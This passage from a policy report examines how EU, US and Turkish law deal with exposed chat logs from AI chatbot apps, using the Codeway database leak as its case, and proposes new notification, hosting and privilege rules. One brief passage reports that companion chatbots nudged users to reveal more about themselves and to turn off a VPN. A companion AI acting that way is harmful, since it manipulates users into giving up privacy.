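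Brombach (2026), in *CRA Reporting*, gives the example of a login flaw that lets attackers read or change other users' data, which could easily describe a wrapper. But he quotes the Act's definition of an exploited flaw, which requires "reliable evidence that it has been abused by a malicious actor". A researcher who reports an open database isn't a malicious actor, and a company without access records may have no evidence about anyone else. The company would therefore have to report the flaw only if it had looked for attackers and found them, which gives it a reason not to look.

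The duty to report severe incidents may fill some of that gap, because it covers incidents that could damage a product's ability to keep sensitive data confidential. But it is debatable whether a careless access rule counts as an "incident".

*How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes a confidential system that sends the notification to national response teams and to ENISA. A journalist therefore can't tell whether a wrapper company has reported anything, even though Brombach calls the notification a "public report". But the Act requires the maker to inform affected users, so a user's copy of that message may be the only public trace.

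The Act's fines also apply only from December 2027, long after the reporting duty begins. Even then, small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour warning deadline.

The main duties could do much more for wrapper users. Makers will have to ship their products with secure default settings and protect them against unauthorised access. National authorities will be able to order an unsafe product off the market, which could hurt a small foreign developer more than an unpaid fine. Apps on sale before the deadline are exempt from these duties until their makers substantially modify them, so an old wrapper that receives only security fixes could stay exempt for years.

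### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Neither test depends on the kind of data involved or requires proof that someone broke into the system.

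This works well for wrappers. If a company advertises "enterprise-grade security", as Codeway did, and lets strangers read its database, the FTC can check the claim against the facts.

The FTC has already brought such a case against a small foreign company. Tapplock, a Canadian maker of internet-connected padlocks, had advertised its product as secure. Researchers found they could get past the login and into other customers' accounts, which included email addresses and the locations of locks. In 2020 Tapplock agreed to an order requiring it to run a security programme and have outsiders assess it every two years. Tapplock paid no fine, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but the FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of the order.

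Counselling apps have paid larger sums. BetterHelp, an online therapy service, agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million for refunds. The FTC had accused it of promising privacy and then sharing email addresses and answers about mental health with Facebook, Snapchat and other advertising companies. Cerebral, another mental health company, agreed to pay more than $7 million in 2024. One allegation was that its login system had exposed some patients' medical files to other patients, a fault that many wrappers could have.

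The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers health apps that fall outside the federal medical privacy law. After a breach, the app must tell the FTC and must also tell its users within 60 days. The rule applies to health records that can draw on several sources, such as what a user types and what a fitness tracker records. A symptom checker or therapy wrapper might qualify. A general chat app probably doesn't, even though many of its users ask about their health.

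The first cases under this rule came in 2023. The prescription discount service GoodRx paid $1.5 million, and the maker of the fertility app Premom paid $100,000. Both had shared health data with other companies without permission, which the rule treats as a breach.

The rule is also the only one of the seven that deals directly with missing evidence. If a stranger had access to the records, the company must assume he acquired them unless it has reliable evidence that he didn't. A company that kept no access logs therefore has to notify.

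The FTC has focused mostly on large companies in its scrutiny of chatbots. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and what they do with personal information from conversations. The orders were for a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation, reportedly including some about privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios.

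The FTC has acted against at least one smaller chatbot company. DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 in a settlement that became final in early 2025. The complaint concerned the quality of its legal help. No known FTC case concerns a wrapper's stored chats.

### When a leaked chat triggers notice in the United States

Every US state has a breach-notification law, but most of these laws cover only listed kinds of data, and private conversations aren't on the lists. Suppose a woman uses a wrapper under the name nightowl77, and a stranger copies her chats. The table shows whether the company would have to tell her under the laws of California, New York and Texas, with the EU and Turkey for comparison.

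| What the stranger copied | California | New York | Texas | EU | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username and a recipe question | No | No | No | Probably not | Yes, if she is identifiable |
| Username and a chat about her diagnosed depression | No | Only if the username identifies her | Only if the username or chat identifies her | Probably | Yes, if she is identifiable |
| Full name and the same chat | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
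| Full name and a confession of an affair | No | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Username and a working password | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |

In California, medical information counts only when it appears with a person's name, both for breach notices and for the right to sue, so a leak of chats with only a username triggers no notice. New York added medical information to its breach notice law in March 2025 and accepts identifiers other than a name, so nightowl77's username might be enough if she also uses it on a public profile. Texas covers any information that identifies a person and relates to their physical or mental health. If nightowl77 mentioned her employer and her street in the chats, a lawyer could argue that the text alone identifies her.

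Under that argument, the company would have to read her chats to decide whether to warn her. A company with 10 million users can't do this by hand, and one that wants to avoid sending notices has little reason to try.

The states also differ on what the stranger must have done to trigger notice. New York's law applies if someone accessed the data, while California and Texas require that someone acquired it, so a stranger who only read chats on a screen might trigger notice in New York alone. A company that doesn't know whether anyone accessed the data will often conclude that it doesn't have to notify anyone.

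Turkey's duty to notify people of a data breach is the broadest. Gün + Partners' *Data Breaches and Their Consequences* explains that a company must tell those affected as soon as possible, even if the risk is low.

### California's companion chatbot law

California's companion chatbot law took effect on 1 January 2026. An operator must make clear that the chatbot isn't human if a user could reasonably think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It must also remind users it knows are children to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

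The law doesn't regulate how operators store conversations. A companion app could meet all its requirements and still leave every user's history open to strangers. The law could even make exposure more harmful, because an operator that records its responses to suicidal users creates particularly sensitive logs. The annual reports that operators must send to the state from July 2027 must not identify users, but that rule doesn't cover the operators' own records.

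The design of these apps makes the omission more serious. Rauh and colleagues found that some entries in a Replika character's "diary" seemed to encourage users to reveal more about themselves. They also saw the companion app Linky suggest that a user turn off a VPN, and found default settings that made profiles public.

### What regulators did about Codeway

Turkey's data protection authority published Codeway's breach notice in January 2026. Gen Temizer's *Two-Minute Recap* (2026), a law firm digest, reports that the notice listed 3,700 affected users. The researcher who found the database reported more than 25 million. Even the sample he certainly copied came from 60,000 users, 16 times the number in the notice.

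The digest doesn't explain the difference. Codeway may have counted only people in Turkey, as the rail company Eurail did in the same digest. If Harry's sample was typical and the 3,700 were its Turkish users, they would make up about 6% of it, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Alternatively, Codeway might have counted only the accounts its records showed someone had opened. The digest gives no date or cause either, so the notice could concern another incident, though the timing makes that unlikely. Anyone citing the 3,700 figure should say that it comes from the company's notice and that its basis is unknown.

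The authority publishes only some of the breach notices it receives, so publication is itself informative. KST LAW's *Quick Read* (2026) reports that the authority had received 1,881 notices since 2017 and made 383 of them public, about one in five. According to Gen Temizer, it considers the kind of breach, the number of people affected and the level of risk when deciding which to publish.

No fine against Codeway or formal investigation of it has become public, though the authority may be examining the company privately. The authority investigates chatbots on its own initiative. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Data Protection Authority opened an ex officio investigation* records that it opened such an investigation into X and xAI over Grok on 11 February 2026, weeks after Codeway's notice.

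KST LAW puts this year's fines for poor security at roughly €5,110 to €340,820. The maximum would cost Codeway about two cents for each of 18 million users. A typical fine would probably be much smaller. According to Gün + Partners (2026), the authority fined 876 organisations 352.5 million lira in total in 2025, an average of about 402,000 lira (€8,000 at KST LAW's exchange rate). These fines covered every kind of violation, including paperwork failures, so the average for a large leak may be higher.

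Turkish law also required Codeway to notify its users, but no published account mentions that it did. The authority now limits the display of notices to 60 days, and KST LAW explains that it may remove a notice sooner if the company proves that it has already told the people affected. If an archived copy of the authority's website shows that Codeway's notice came down early, that would suggest the company had provided such proof.

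There is no known action by an EU authority, the FTC or a US state either. Spain's authority would be a natural one to ask, because Codeway has staff in Barcelona. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began almost eight months after Codeway fixed the fault.

Under the GDPR, a user can complain to the data protection authority where she lives, which must handle the complaint and tell her the outcome. She should include the app's name, the dates she used it, any promise it made about security, and a saved copy of the news report. The FTC also takes complaints from individuals, but it doesn't resolve them one by one.

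### New rules that lawmakers could adopt

The Codeway case leaves two problems. The access rule was open from the start, and millions of people may never have heard about the exposure. Few proposals deal with both.

A US state could help people learn when their chats are exposed by adding chat logs to the definition of personal information in its breach law. The definition could cover any stored private conversation linked to an account, whether or not the user's name appears beside it. This would cover nightowl77, and the company wouldn't have to search her messages for a diagnosis. Notices would become more frequent, and many would concern recipes and homework, so people might start ignoring them. A state could limit that by exempting chats that the company encrypted with keys the stranger couldn't reach.

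A wider definition would still fail where the company can't tell whether anyone accessed the chats. The state should therefore borrow the presumption from the Health Breach Notification Rule and extend it from access to exposure. If strangers could have read the chats, the company would have to notify users unless it had reliable records showing that nobody did. Companies would object that they'd have to announce leaks that never happened. They could avoid this by paying for access logs, which cost far less than most breaches.

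Requiring safe defaults from backend hosts would prevent more exposures than any notice. The requirement would bind a few large companies that regulators can already reach, and it would protect users of wrappers anywhere in the world. The Cyber Resilience Act's rule on secure defaults may not cover hosts such as Firebase, because they sell a cloud service more than a product. NIS2, another EU law, requires cloud companies to manage their own security risks but has few rules on the settings their customers choose.

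A rule for hosts would need to be specific to be useful, because Google could argue that it already meets a general duty to be "secure by default". The rule should require hosts to give the warning that Firebase's console lacked and to get the owner's confirmation that open data is meant to be public. Hosts could fairly object that this makes them responsible for other people's mistakes, but the burden is small if their duty ends once they have warned the owner and received an answer.

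Lawmakers could also require Apple and Google to run the two-account test before they approve an app. This would reach small developers abroad who ignore regulators' letters, because few of them can do without the stores. But it wouldn't cover wrappers that exist only as websites, and it would give Apple and Google another reason to reject apps that compete with their own. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by publishing the test, limiting it to apps that store private conversations, and letting developers appeal to someone outside the store.

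The host rule should probably come first, because it prevents the most exposures for the least effort and needs the fewest inspectors. The wider definition should come with it, since some databases will stay open whatever the hosts do. Store checks make sense for popular apps if the first two measures don't reduce exposures.

### What a legal privilege would and wouldn't protect

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued since 2025 that conversations with AI should have something like the protection people get when they talk to a lawyer or doctor. This protection, called privilege, lets a person refuse to reveal a confidential conversation in court and usually lets them stop the other party from revealing it.

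There is a serious case for a legal privilege covering conversations with AI. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court protected a police officer's conversations with her therapist, reasoning that people won't speak openly if a court may later hear what they said. Many people now tell a chatbot the same things, but those conversations currently have little protection. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case were not privileged. In 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

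There are good objections to a privilege for AI chats. It could keep chat logs out of court even when they are the best evidence of a planned crime, or of a chatbot's part in a user's death. The family could generally waive the privilege after a death if it belonged to the user, but if it belonged to the company, the company could use it to hide its product's failures. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a request for a recipe deserves the same protection as a confession.

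A privilege is a rule about evidence. It limits what a judge can order a wrapper to produce and what a prosecutor can use at trial. Police who seize a company's servers might also have to keep privileged chats away from the investigators. But a privilege doesn't stop a stranger who finds an open database, because he can get the chats without a court order. The database returns them when he requests them because its access rule allows it. Vastaamo's patients already had a legal right to confidentiality when a hacker took their therapy notes.

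A leak could weaken the privilege, since courts sometimes treat a conversation as no longer confidential if the person who holds the privilege took too little care to protect it. A new law should state that the user keeps the privilege even if a company exposes her chats by mistake. It should also require the company to secure the chats, because a user who believes the app is as confidential as her therapist will probably tell it more.
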